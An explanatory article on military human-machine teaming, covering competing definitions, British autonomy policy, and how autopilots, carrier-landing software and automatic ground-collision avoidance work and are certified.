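# Human-machine teaming in military operations: what the term covers and why it is hard to regulate

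## What militaries mean by human-machine teaming

Human-machine teaming (HMT) is a military term for arrangements in which people and machines share a task and adjust to each other. Computers can search large volumes of data quickly and repeat a precise action without tiring, while people are generally better at reading an unfamiliar situation and judging what matters. Military planners therefore expect a force that combines the two well to beat one that relies on either alone.

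Interest in human-machine teaming has grown along with the number of robots on the battlefield. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) traced this interest to several pressures in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Armies lose equipment fast in modern war (Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month), so they want large numbers of cheap machines alongside their few expensive ones. They want those machines to do more on their own, because communications fail in contested areas and one soldier can steer only a limited number of drones. They also want to keep people involved, partly for ethical reasons and partly because AI systems can fail in surprising ways.

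The term covers a very wide range of equipment. In Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming*, Julie Obenauer Motley, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, applied it to reconnaissance drone swarms, ground vehicles that help soldiers clear buildings, and airline autopilots, an early form already in wide use. An autopilot holds the height and heading that a pilot has set. The drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, and the person in charge directs the group without steering any one of them. An official deciding when to field such systems and how to monitor them afterwards learns very little from knowing that both are called human-machine teaming.

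### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Arguments about HMT borrow their vocabulary from older arguments about machines, and writers often run the terms together.

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed function by rules its designers set in advance. Anti-lock brakes, for example, ease the brake whenever a sensor detects that a wheel is about to lock. The UK Ministry of Defence's planning paper *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) defines automation similarly in its glossary, and adds that anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output.

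Autonomy means that a machine chooses how to reach a goal, within limits, without step-by-step instruction. The ministry's paper gives an example of an order for such a machine: go to this map square, watch an area, report any enemy units, and otherwise stay silent except for a status report every three days. The person giving the order does not choose the route or the camera angle. Under the ministry's definition, the overall activity of an autonomous uncrewed system is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. Testers can therefore only sample the surveillance machine's behaviour in as many situations as is practical, whereas they can check anti-lock brakes against the rules.

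The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and "in", "on" and "out of" describe the person's role in it. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete the act alone. For example, software marks a vehicle on a drone operator's screen, but nothing fires until the operator gives the order. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's automatic gun works this way if it fires at incoming missiles while a sailor at the console can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in once the machine is running. A landmine is the simplest example. The US definition of an autonomous weapon similarly depends on whether the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

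HMT concerns the relation between the person and the machine. Motley, at Brookings, warned against treating it as another word for AI or autonomy. Autonomy is also distinct from sophistication. A landmine works with no human in the loop but is very simple, whereas very sophisticated image software may do nothing until somebody clicks. Neither quality is enough to make a machine part of a team, so software whose recommendations keep soldiers alive can still be a tool, as can a machine that acts without human input.

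The loop terms also suggest more human control than there often is. The UK Ministry of Defence described trials in 2016 by its research laboratory and the company Qinetiq, which found that one operator could handle up to four or five uncrewed systems, provided that none of them needed concentrated attention. An operator could keep watching four video feeds, but flying one aircraft through complex terrain while avoiding threats took all of the operator's attention and left none for the other systems. A person who is nominally on the loop for five systems may therefore be out of the loop for four of them. The ministry also warned that if software filters information so heavily that only one rational choice remains, a person in the loop who approves that choice creates only "the illusion of a human made decision".

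### Definitions from narrow to broad

In its narrowest sense, human-machine teaming means operating crewed vehicles together with uncrewed ones. This is crewed-uncrewed teaming, which officials used to call "manned-unmanned teaming". Its best-known form is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed fighter and takes its tasks from the pilot. This definition is easy to apply because anyone can see whether one vehicle has a crew and the other does not. But it does not cover how the two work together, so a regulator cannot use it to distinguish a drone that the pilot steers by hand from one that plans its own attack run. It also excludes the autopilot, which involves only one aircraft, and any software that runs on an ordinary computer.

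Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues wrote *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (2024) for two think tanks, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States, after three joint workshops with military and technical specialists. The paper distinguishes human-machine collaboration, which concerns mental work and above all decision-making, from human-machine teaming, which concerns a wider range of complex tasks in physical space. It defines teaming as a complex military process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the person and the machine.

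Their example is a drone in contested airspace. The operator's control and the rules of engagement limit what the drone does. The drone classifies targets without direct help, and its reports can change the operator's next decision. They contrasted this with artillery, which they called basically linear. The crew knows what the gun can do and can predict the outcome, barring anomalies and miscalculation, and the gun produces no behaviour or information of its own for the crew to consider. They also ruled out full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system. They treated interdependence, which lies between these two extremes, as the defining characteristic of both collaboration and teaming.

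This is probably the most useful of the military definitions, because it sets a lower and an upper limit and gives a reason for each. It is still hard to apply to borderline cases. An artillery crew that corrects its aim after watching where a shell lands is also in a feedback loop, so the definition depends almost entirely on whether the machine generates something "independently". A radar warning receiver does that, but few people would call it a teammate. The boundary between collaboration and teaming is also loose, and Kaushal and colleagues accepted that the most advanced applications will contain elements of both.

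Joint Concept Note 1/18 is broader. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the UK Ministry of Defence's in-house body for long-range thinking, wrote it to guide the design of British forces out to 2035. The note does not formally define HMT. It comes closest in a sentence that says future military advantage lies in "the effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems". It describes these systems as human-machine teams and says they should exploit the capabilities of people and technologies to outperform opponents.

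The key word there is "effective", which the paper illustrates with chess. A 2005 tournament was open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, beating grandmasters who had strong machines of their own. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The British planners inferred that armies would gain more from combining people and algorithms well than from owning the best algorithm. They also warned against automating whatever is easy to automate and leaving people to do the rest, which they thought produces systems that are cheap but less resilient and less effective.

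Rickli and colleagues cited this wording as an example of what they called the field's "deep definitional crisis". They tested it on a scene familiar from Ukraine, in which an operator flies a drone, image-recognition software on the drone identifies a target, the operator passes the location to an artillery unit, and the artillery destroys the target. The scene fits the British wording because a person, a robot and AI work together effectively. Yet nothing in it resembles a team, because the drone and its operator have no common picture of the situation and do not swap tasks as circumstances change. They concluded that the term has no analytical use if it covers every interaction with a machine.

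The criticism is logically sound, but the planners had not tried to supply what it calls for. A loose phrase does little harm in a paper meant to get officers thinking about force design, but it does harm when others copy it into documents that need a definition. The British Army did this in the glossary of its later *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. According to the entry for "Human-Machine Team", human-machine teaming "articulates the challenges and opportunities" of robotics and AI and identifies how to achieve military advantage. The ministry had used that sentence to describe the purpose of its own paper, *Human-Machine Teaming*, so the Army's glossary gives a description of a document as the meaning of the term.

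The body of the Army's paper is more informative, sorting teams into three stages by how much the soldier has to do. In "enhanced" teams the soldier controls the machine, which is added to an existing unit and serves as a tool. In "integrated" teams the Army designs the unit around people and machines together, and the soldier gives the machine tasks. In "supervised" teams the machine outperforms people and needs only enough supervision "to retain meaningful human control". The Army planned an enhanced light brigade by 2025, integrated brigades by 2030 and machines throughout the division by 2035. It uses the word "team" even for the first stage, where by its own account the machine is only a tool.

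Nurkin and Siegel (2023) proposed the broadest definition in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They described HMT as a relationship made up of people, machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces they use to interact. The machine must have "a degree of agency to make determinations", but it does not need a body. They argued that the overwhelming majority of interactions between people and AI agents involve algorithms with no physical form, and that a definition limited to robots would cause the Pentagon to overlook uses in intelligence, planning, logistics and office administration.

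The definition determines whether Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects of interest in surveillance footage, counts as HMT. Nurkin and Siegel cited it as an example of HMT. Under the RUSI and SCSP distinction, it would be collaboration rather than teaming, because it helps with a mental task and moves nothing in physical space. Rickli and colleagues placed it somewhere between a tool and a collaborator and denied that it was a teammate, because the software plays no part in deciding who does what. A rule for "human-machine teams" would therefore cover Maven under the first definition but not the other two, even if everyone agreed on what the software does.

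American official usage has been no more settled. Nurkin and Siegel said they addressed their proposal to the US Department of Defense because most people pictured HMT as a person working with one to several hundred uncrewed vehicles. The department had been promoting the term since at least November 2015, when its news service ran a headline in which the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, called human-machine teaming the future of defence technology. By 2017 it was describing Maven as a way for people and computers to "work symbiotically". But in 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's research arm, announced a programme to give machines basic social skills. Rickli and colleagues reported that DARPA named AI's inability to model its human partners as the biggest obstacle "preventing effective human-machine teaming today". DARPA therefore considered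 effective teaming not yet achieved, while other parts of the department were using the language of partnership to describe equipment on order.

NATO members supplement the alliance's shared vocabulary with national definitions. Britain keeps its definitions of automated and autonomous systems in a national supplement to NATOTerm, the alliance's terminology database. The British Army took its definition of "interoperability" from NATOTerm, but its definitions of "automated system" and "human-machine team" from British papers. Allies who exercise together can therefore agree on what interoperability means before they agree on how to define their machines.

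### Tools and teammates

Researchers have tried to define human-machine teaming by asking what a machine must do to be more than a tool. Motley, at Brookings, reported two tests from the research literature.

One test, based on reasoning, counts a machine as a teammate if it draws inferences and new insights from information, finds evidence that tests assumptions, debates whether a proposition is valid, proposes solutions to unstructured problems, and takes part in decision-making with people. The other test, based on action, requires a teammate to pursue the same goals as its human counterparts, be able to affect the current situation, and coordinate its actions with theirs. Tools, by this account, "handle inputs, not goals"; they need direct instruction before they act and complete only the functions assigned to them.

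An autopilot that holds a set course fails both tests, which suggests that everyday use of the label has drifted somewhat from the research. The tests can also give different results for the same system. A reconnaissance swarm coordinates and affects the situation when it rearranges itself to keep an area in view, but it doesn't debate or propose anything. A planning assistant that argues with a staff officer about the enemy's likely route does most of what the reasoning list requires, but it may be unable to change anything outside the conversation. Anyone judging whether a particular system is a teammate first has to decide which of these abilities matters for their purpose.

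The requirement of shared goals is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a machine having a goal. A homing missile has one in the thin sense that it corrects its course towards a target. If that is enough, many old weapons are teammates, but if the machine must hold the goal as its own, perhaps none are. Motley noted that other scholars avoid the problem by describing HMT through its aims or its ideal future state, or by treating it as a field of study, and judged that all these efforts would be inadequate for a policymaker.

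Rickli and colleagues used the strictest definition. They started from a standard account of human teams, in which two or more people work interdependently and adaptively toward a common goal, each with a role. They then adopted a definition by Berretta and colleagues that extends this account to AI. It requires people and partly autonomous systems to have complementary abilities, change roles as the work proceeds, communicate in both directions, and share their intentions and their understanding of the situation. It also requires trust. By this definition, anything less is a person using a tool, however advanced. Rickli and colleagues arranged real systems on a continuum from tool to team, and in early 2024 they placed the loyal wingman closer to a team than Maven, but still short of a full one.

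The opposite view is that no machine should be called a teammate. Quentin Ladetto, who commissioned the Geneva study for the Swiss defence procurement agency's technology arm, asked in its preface whether it would be better to replace "team" with "interaction" or "use", which would keep the machine an instrument however capable it became. The study also cites scholars who hold that only humans can team and want to stop describing machines in human terms. One of them is the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro, whose article on commanders' liability is titled "A Weapon Is No Subordinate".

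Calling a machine a teammate matters mainly because of responsibility. Members of a human team can answer for what they did. They can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish them if they do not. A machine can do none of these things in any sense that a court would recognise. An operator who comes to think of targeting software as a colleague may feel less need to check its targets, and may see a wrong target as the software's mistake. People already sometimes defer to an automated system over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. This happens even with machines that nobody calls teammates, so the word can at most add to the bias, but that is still a reason for caution in a manual that soldiers will read.

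The reply is that interdependence is a real property of some systems, and designers who ignore it create problems. Kaushal and colleagues pointed out that people and machines still have to work together after one link in the chain is automated, although the boundary between them moves. Designers therefore have to ask what the operator will be looking at when the machine fails and how much time will be left to take over, as well as whether the machine works. Motley's Brookings account of testing supports this. Good results for the machine and the operator separately do not predict how the two will perform together, because each behaves differently when paired with the other and a failure can come from the interaction alone.

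The two positions are more compatible than they look, because the objection is mainly to the word "teammate" and the reply mainly defends a way of engineering. A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed took roughly this middle position, saying that machines differ inherently from people and so shouldn't be judged by the standard of human teamwork. Rickli and colleagues disagreed and thought that anyone who builds such teams must also address the philosophical and social questions. On responsibility, at least, an army can keep the team language and still treat the machine legally as a tool. The British Army did so when it wrote that commanders would remain "wholly accountable" for what their robotic systems do and that military systems would always keep a "safety catch".

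In *Give us a hand, mate!*, Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) reviewed British and American work on HMT and found that people and machines still usually worked alongside each other, with separate functions in a predictable process. Machines, they wrote, "fall short of being a team member", meaning someone you could ask to give you a hand. The paper grew out of a 2023 conference session in London, so it is a better guide to the research of that period than to the newest systems. Its opening claim about the source of future military advantage repeats the 2018 British concept note almost word for word.

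### How a definition shaped British policy

Disputes over definitions can have practical consequences. When Nevada legislators wrote a law to allow driverless cars on public roads, they defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decision-making. That definition also covered ordinary modern cars with features such as crash-avoidance systems, so the law unintentionally placed heavy restrictions on vehicle sales. The legislators quickly repealed it. The UK Ministry of Defence cites the case in Joint Concept Note 1/18 as a warning against creating legal obligations before anyone understands the technology.

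Britain's definition of an autonomous system was too narrow. The Ministry of Defence defined it as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry also said that it had no lethal autonomous weapons in operation and no plans to develop them. *Shifting definitions* (2018), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, pointed out that no existing weapon understood intent and that, by the ministry's own admission, perhaps none ever would. Ministers could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without limiting how much autonomy British weapons acquired. Article 36 added that the definition had left Britain unable to contribute much of substance to the UN talks in Geneva, where other governments were discussing weapons that might be built.

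A House of Lords committee on AI asked the government to bring the definition into line with the rest of the world's. Members of Parliament pressed the defence minister, Mark Lancaster, to amend it, and the government refused.

The concept note, published in May 2018, includes a two-page annex on the meaning of autonomy. In it, the ministry acknowledged that people used the word in different ways. Soldiers and engineers tend to call a system autonomous if it runs for a long time with little oversight, and by that standard even a landmine can qualify. In legal and ethical debate, the word often implies agency and independent decision-making, which no machine would possess in the foreseeable future. The ministry suggested that autonomy is often more useful as a relative term for how far a system can accomplish a particular task, and that commanders might adjust the level of autonomy for each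 function as they balanced risk against efficiency.

Article 36 saw the annex as a limited shift. The ministry had neither rejected nor replaced the old definition, and the glossary of the same note reprinted it. But in the group's reading, officials now had room to discuss which functions a machine should perform and which a person should keep. The text of the annex supports that reading, though Article 36 had lobbied for change and had an obvious interest in finding it. The group also advised Britain not to hurry into a new definition, and instead to spell out what human control it required when forces identify a target and choose to attack it at a particular place and time.

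A definition that depends on understanding also gets weaker as machines improve. The ministry's own example of a surveillance order, which includes an area to watch and a rule about when to break silence, is already close to an expression of intent. Once a machine can follow orders like that, a government that keeps the 2018 wording has to argue about whether the machine truly understands them, although the question that matters to anyone nearby is what the machine can do without human approval.

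According to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, Britain now applies a policy of "meaningful human control" to AI-enabled systems, including human responsibility and accountability, and does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement. This describes only present use, whereas the pledge in the concept note also covered plans. Computer Weekly reported that when a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, urged the government to "proceed with caution", ministers replied that caution was already embedded throughout their approach.

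The largest current test of that policy is the Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect British sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025 and promised a first version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. POST described it as decision support for human operators and gave a hypothetical example in which a radar detects a suspected tank, the system alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, the drone confirms the position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. How much judgement the commander exercises depends on how many alternatives the screen shows and for how long. The ministry raised this worry about illusory decisions in 2018. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists "Assume automation; prove trust" among its design principles. The ministry asks suppliers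 to design for operations at machine speed and to earn trust through security, explainability and audit trails that nobody can alter.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in August 2026 that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The government's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and for openness about how the armed forces use these systems, and warned that rapid investment without these measures could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They also noted that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly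 the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked the government how it was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran answered for the Foreign Office on 20 October, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026). She said Britain had co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI in the military domain and contributed to the Secretary-General's report that followed. It was also co-sponsoring REAIM, an international process on responsible military AI, and working with NATO allies on the alliance's approach. Kumaran spoke of building understanding of the risks and of practical measures to reduce them. She did not propose binding rules or define the systems they would cover.

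## Autopilots, carrier-landing aids and automatic collision avoidance

Flying aids are the oldest and least controversial systems that people call human-machine teaming. Each does one narrow job. An autopilot holds a course, the US Navy's carrier-landing software coordinates a jet's controls as it descends to the deck, and automatic ground-collision avoidance pulls a fighter out of a dive when the pilot fails to. They differ considerably in how much they leave to the pilot.

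### How an autopilot holds an altitude

An autopilot is a feedback loop. It repeatedly measures a quantity such as altitude, compares the reading with the value the pilot has set, and moves the controls to reduce the difference.

Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot to hold 10,000 feet and a downdraught pushes the aircraft to 9,900. A simple autopilot might command a climb of 5 feet per minute for every foot of shortfall, which here is 500 feet per minute. If it reads the altitude every six seconds, the aircraft gains 50 feet before the next reading, and the commanded climb halves to 250 feet per minute.

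| Time | Measured altitude | Shortfall | Commanded climb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | 9,900 ft | 100 ft | 500 ft per minute |
| 6 seconds | 9,950 ft | 50 ft | 250 ft per minute |
| 12 seconds | 9,975 ft | 25 ft | 125 ft per minute |
| 18 seconds | 9,987.5 ft | 12.5 ft | 62.5 ft per minute |

A real autopilot repeats the cycle many times a second, so the aircraft returns to its altitude without visible steps. Engineers still have to choose the strength of the correction carefully. With a rule of 20 feet per minute for every foot and the same six-second interval, the aircraft would climb 200 feet between readings to 10,100, descend 200 feet to 9,900, and keep alternating between the two. Such a fault is easy to find on paper or in a simulator, because the rule is short and never changes.

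An autothrottle uses the same kind of loop to control airspeed by adjusting engine thrust. The pilot chooses the altitude, speed and route, decides when to switch the automation on and off, and has to notice when events have made those settings wrong. A loop set to hold 10,000 feet will keep the aircraft at that altitude even if an 11,000-foot mountain is ahead, because terrain is not one of its inputs.

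### MAGIC CARPET and the carrier landing

MAGIC CARPET, which the US Navy now calls Precision Landing Mode, is landing software for the F/A-18 Super Hornet fighter and its electronic-warfare variant, the EA-18G Growler. It helps most in roughly the last 18 seconds before touchdown, which pilots call the groove.

Captain David Kindley, then the Navy's programme manager for both aircraft, explained the conventional method to the magazine of the pilots' association AOPA. The pilot watches a set of lights on the ship, known as the meatball, that shows the glide slope, and uses engine power to correct the jet's height. The pilot also makes small banks to stay lined up with the deck, which is moving forward and to the right, and must keep the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, at about 8 degrees. In the final seconds, the jet flies through a pocket of rough air behind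 the ship's superstructure.

These corrections interfere with one another. A pilot who rolls to fix the line-up also has to raise the nose slightly and add some rudder. In the U.S. Navy's *Magic Carpet Lands Aboard Washington* (2016), Kindley said a small change to any one of the three used to affect the other two. According to the same release, a landing could require hundreds of individual adjustments.

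Carrier-landing software lets the pilot command the jet's path directly with the stick, after pressing a button while turning towards the ship. A Navy spokesman explained in Route Fifty's *Carrier landings as smooth as magic carpet rides* (2016) that the pilot no longer has to work out which pitch and thrust will produce the desired angle of descent, because the flight control computer does that. It moves the flaps, elevators and ailerons together, while the autothrottle controls power. The software also allows for the ship's speed, so the pilot can relax the stick once the jet is on the right path. If the jet drifts low, the pilot pulls back until the ship's landing lights line up again and then lets go.

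According to Kindley, as reported by AOPA, a pilot makes 200 to 300 small corrections in the groove without the software, about 20 when using it for the first time, and fewer than 10 with practice. These figures count only the pilot's corrections, and the control surfaces still move constantly, faster than anyone could move them by hand. Landings also became more precise. In tests, pilots touched down within 40 feet either side of the same spot without the software and within 18 feet with it.

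In a five-day sea trial in June 2016, crews flew 598 approaches and missed the arresting wires once, although they deliberately stressed the system and flew some approaches on one engine. They were test pilots, however, not typical users. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute reported that successful boarding rates rose from 92 to 98 per cent, but that figure also came from an insider, one of the software's developers. An upgrade that began reaching the fleet in autumn 2020 lets pilots use the mode after some failures, including the loss of an engine, according to NAVAIR's *Navy’s latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021). NAVAIR buys and certifies the Navy's aircraft.

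The Navy's automatic carrier landing system, which can land an aircraft without the pilot's hands on the stick, made its first landing at sea in 1957. But it depends on a precision radar aboard the ship and a radio link to the aircraft, and, as Kindley put it, "If you transmit, you can be found." It also needs a longer approach, which slows the recovery of a whole air wing. MAGIC CARPET, which came about sixty years later, therefore leaves more to the pilot. The Navy is now extending the idea to helicopters. NAWCAD's *Navy’s ‘Magic Carpet’ for H-60 successfully demonstrated in flight* (2026) described the first test flight, on 27 February, of a landing aid for the H-60 family.

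This software has changed how pilots learn. NAVAIR said the software cut carrier-qualification training by up to half. Air Force Times (2025) reported that by September 2025 student pilots no longer needed a carrier landing to earn their wings. AVweb's *Navy Ends Carrier Qualification Requirement for Student Pilots* reports that future fighter pilots now make their first carrier landings in the squadrons that prepare them for a particular aircraft. One reason for the change is that the Navy's training jet lacks the software, so students were practising a technique they would rarely use again. The War Zone found that a few students were still qualifying on carriers in training.

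The Naval Institute article raised the concern that Navy pilots may eventually forget how to land by hand, but argued that any electrical failure bad enough to disable the software would rule out a manual landing anyway. This argument doesn't cover cases where the software is running but doing the wrong thing. The pilot then has to recognise the error, which is harder for someone who has never flown a normal approach by hand.

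### Taking control to avoid the ground

MAGIC CARPET carries out the pilot's commands, whereas the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) briefly takes control of the aircraft from the pilot. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force's research laboratory developed Auto GCAS for the F-16.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance addresses what aviators call controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be focused on a target, may have lost track of which way is up, or may have blacked out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributed 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An Air Force flight-test engineer quoted in Fabara's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counted 34 such crashes in the service's F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

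The system continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a profile of the land ahead, built from terrain data stored on board. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is clear. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time. A disoriented pilot can also start an automatic recovery.

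A rough calculation shows why the system waits so long. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. Allowing for gravity, a 5 g pull bends its path into an arc with a radius of about 1,560 metres, and levelling out along that arc takes about 210 metres of height. If rolling upright takes one second, the jet needs about 335 metres, which it would lose in 2.7 seconds of diving, plus whatever safety margin the designers add. A system that acted ten seconds before impact would keep interrupting pilots who dive at the ground on purpose, as they do on strafing runs.

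In one rescue, Auto GCAS saved a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard who had lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The jet was heading for the ground when the system began to roll it upright. The student came round during the recovery and helped pull the jet up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the incident and includes video from the jet's head-up display. A pilot with Auto GCAS is normally "on the loop", able to watch the system and cancel its actions. The system is most valuable when the pilot is "out of the loop", as the student was while unconscious.

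According to Lockheed Martin (2019), the software on the F-35 prompts the pilot before it acts, takes control only if the pilot does not respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014, according to the latest count. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, gave that count when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language report of 2 December. The count deserves some caution because it comes from the seller and may be several years old. The company's web page gives the same total next to plans for 2019 and 2020 that are still listed as upcoming. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*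 gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Even this lower count exceeds the forecast that Fabara reported before the system was in service, which was 10 lives saved over the remaining life of the Air Force's F-16 fleet.

Counting saves also requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. Of three incidents involving the F-22, which uses a different version of the system, Lockheed Martin counted only one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

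### How fixed automation gets approved

In airworthiness certification, an aviation authority establishes that an aircraft in a particular configuration is safe to fly within stated limits. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft and the armed services certify their own. New flight software changes the configuration, so the authority has to assess the aircraft again.

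The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has a narrow task, which makes its failures manageable. It can go wrong in two main ways, by failing to pull up when it should or by pulling up when it shouldn't, and its designers judged the second to be worse. According to an introduction to the technology from the FAA VAIL Project, the most important requirement is "Do No Harm", meaning that the system must never make flying less safe. If it misses an unusual dive, the pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it, but if it takes the controls during a low attack run, it could cause a crash.

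Testers can then look for both errors. By the autumn of 2010, the U.S. Air Force had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. The Navy and Marine Corps have since tested a version for older F/A-18 Hornets that gives visible and audible warnings before it intervenes. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) described 32 flights to check the response to different dives, 16 to look for false alarms over desert and mountains, and 16 to test the whole system. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Burchett, who commanded one of the two squadrons, said that software meant to override a pilot called for "extreme diligence".

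The tests revealed only minor anomalies, and the jets behaved as the simulator had predicted. The match with the simulator is probably the more useful result, because nobody can safely fly the worst cases. If the model is right about the dives that pilots can survive, engineers have some reason to trust its predictions about the others. Kindley, who also handled this question for the Super Hornet, had warned reporters about the cost of testing, asking "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground", Defense Daily reported. One known limit is that older Hornets have manual throttles, so the system can steer the jet but cannot add power.

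Civil rules make this search for failures systematic by requiring manufacturers to work out what happens when each part fails. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be. FAA guidance limits a failure that would destroy an airliner to roughly one in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that either pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over how it flies, so after an accident there is a named person who had the power to intervene.

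This method depends on a fixed rule and a fixed task, so it is less suited to software that learns from data. Europe's aviation regulator has drawn up separate classes for AI. Even a familiar function can be unreliable in a new product. In April 2026 a prototype uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-42, crashed because of a glitch in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

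Slow approval can also lead to deaths. The Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) argue that in many cases "human distrust of automation is the killer", and give the long delay in fielding Auto GCAS as an example. The Navy has since acknowledged in budget documents, quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades.

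### A crew that misread its automation

Certification covers the machine better than it covers the crew's understanding of it. On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot at the controls selected an autopilot mode to bring it down. Because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, the autopilot began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

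In that combination of settings, the autothrottle stopped controlling airspeed, but the pilot believed it still was. The speed fell to about 103 knots against a target of 137, and the crew tried to climb away only in the last few seconds. The aircraft struck the sea wall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, and failing to watch the airspeed. Its list of contributing causes included the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it. The autothrottle had worked as designed and would have passed a test on its own. A pilot who understood the modes would have pushed the levers forward.

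The same weakness also affects small private aircraft. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports an American safety committee's warning that over-reliance on autopilots and fading hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Auto GCAS could catch some of these errors, but it could also encourage them if pilots came to count on a rescue. Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led F-35 testing, said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* that pilots "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch" and should fly as if it were not there. An operator who fields such a system therefore has to keep watching how crews use it long after the software has passed its tests, because checking the software would not reveal changes in behavior such as how low pilots are willing to fly.

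### Whether these systems are teams

The case for calling these systems and their pilots teams is stronger than the systems' simplicity suggests. In the U.S. Air Force's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons, who studies trust in machines for the Air Force, gave the cartoon paper clip that used to pop up on office computers as an example of a design that added no benefit. He said it annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent with its users". The article then presents Auto GCAS as a design that works. A pilot wants to survive, and the software's only function is to prevent a crash. MAGIC CARPET divides the work sensibly, leaving the pilot to judge the approach while the computer makes hundreds of fast corrections. Considering the pilot and the machine together is also useful in practice, because the Asiana crash resulted from how the crew and the automation combined.

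However, the human does nearly all the adjusting. With a carrier-landing aid, a pilot learns over several landings to make fewer than ten inputs instead of twenty, but the software follows the same rules on every approach. An autopilot cannot question the altitude it is set to hold. Auto GCAS, unlike an autopilot holding a set altitude, acts on its own calculation, but it has only one manoeuvre and cannot discuss it with the pilot. All three are tools by the stricter tests for distinguishing tools from teammates.

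The stronger objection to using the word "team" for these systems is practical. The authorities that approved them did not need the word, because they could specify the task and test for errors. Adding the label now could subject the systems to rules written for quite different machines, much as Nevada's law on driverless cars also covered ordinary crash-avoidance systems. A requirement that a person approve each action in advance may be reasonable for software that proposes targets, but it would prevent Auto GCAS from recovering the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious.

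## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

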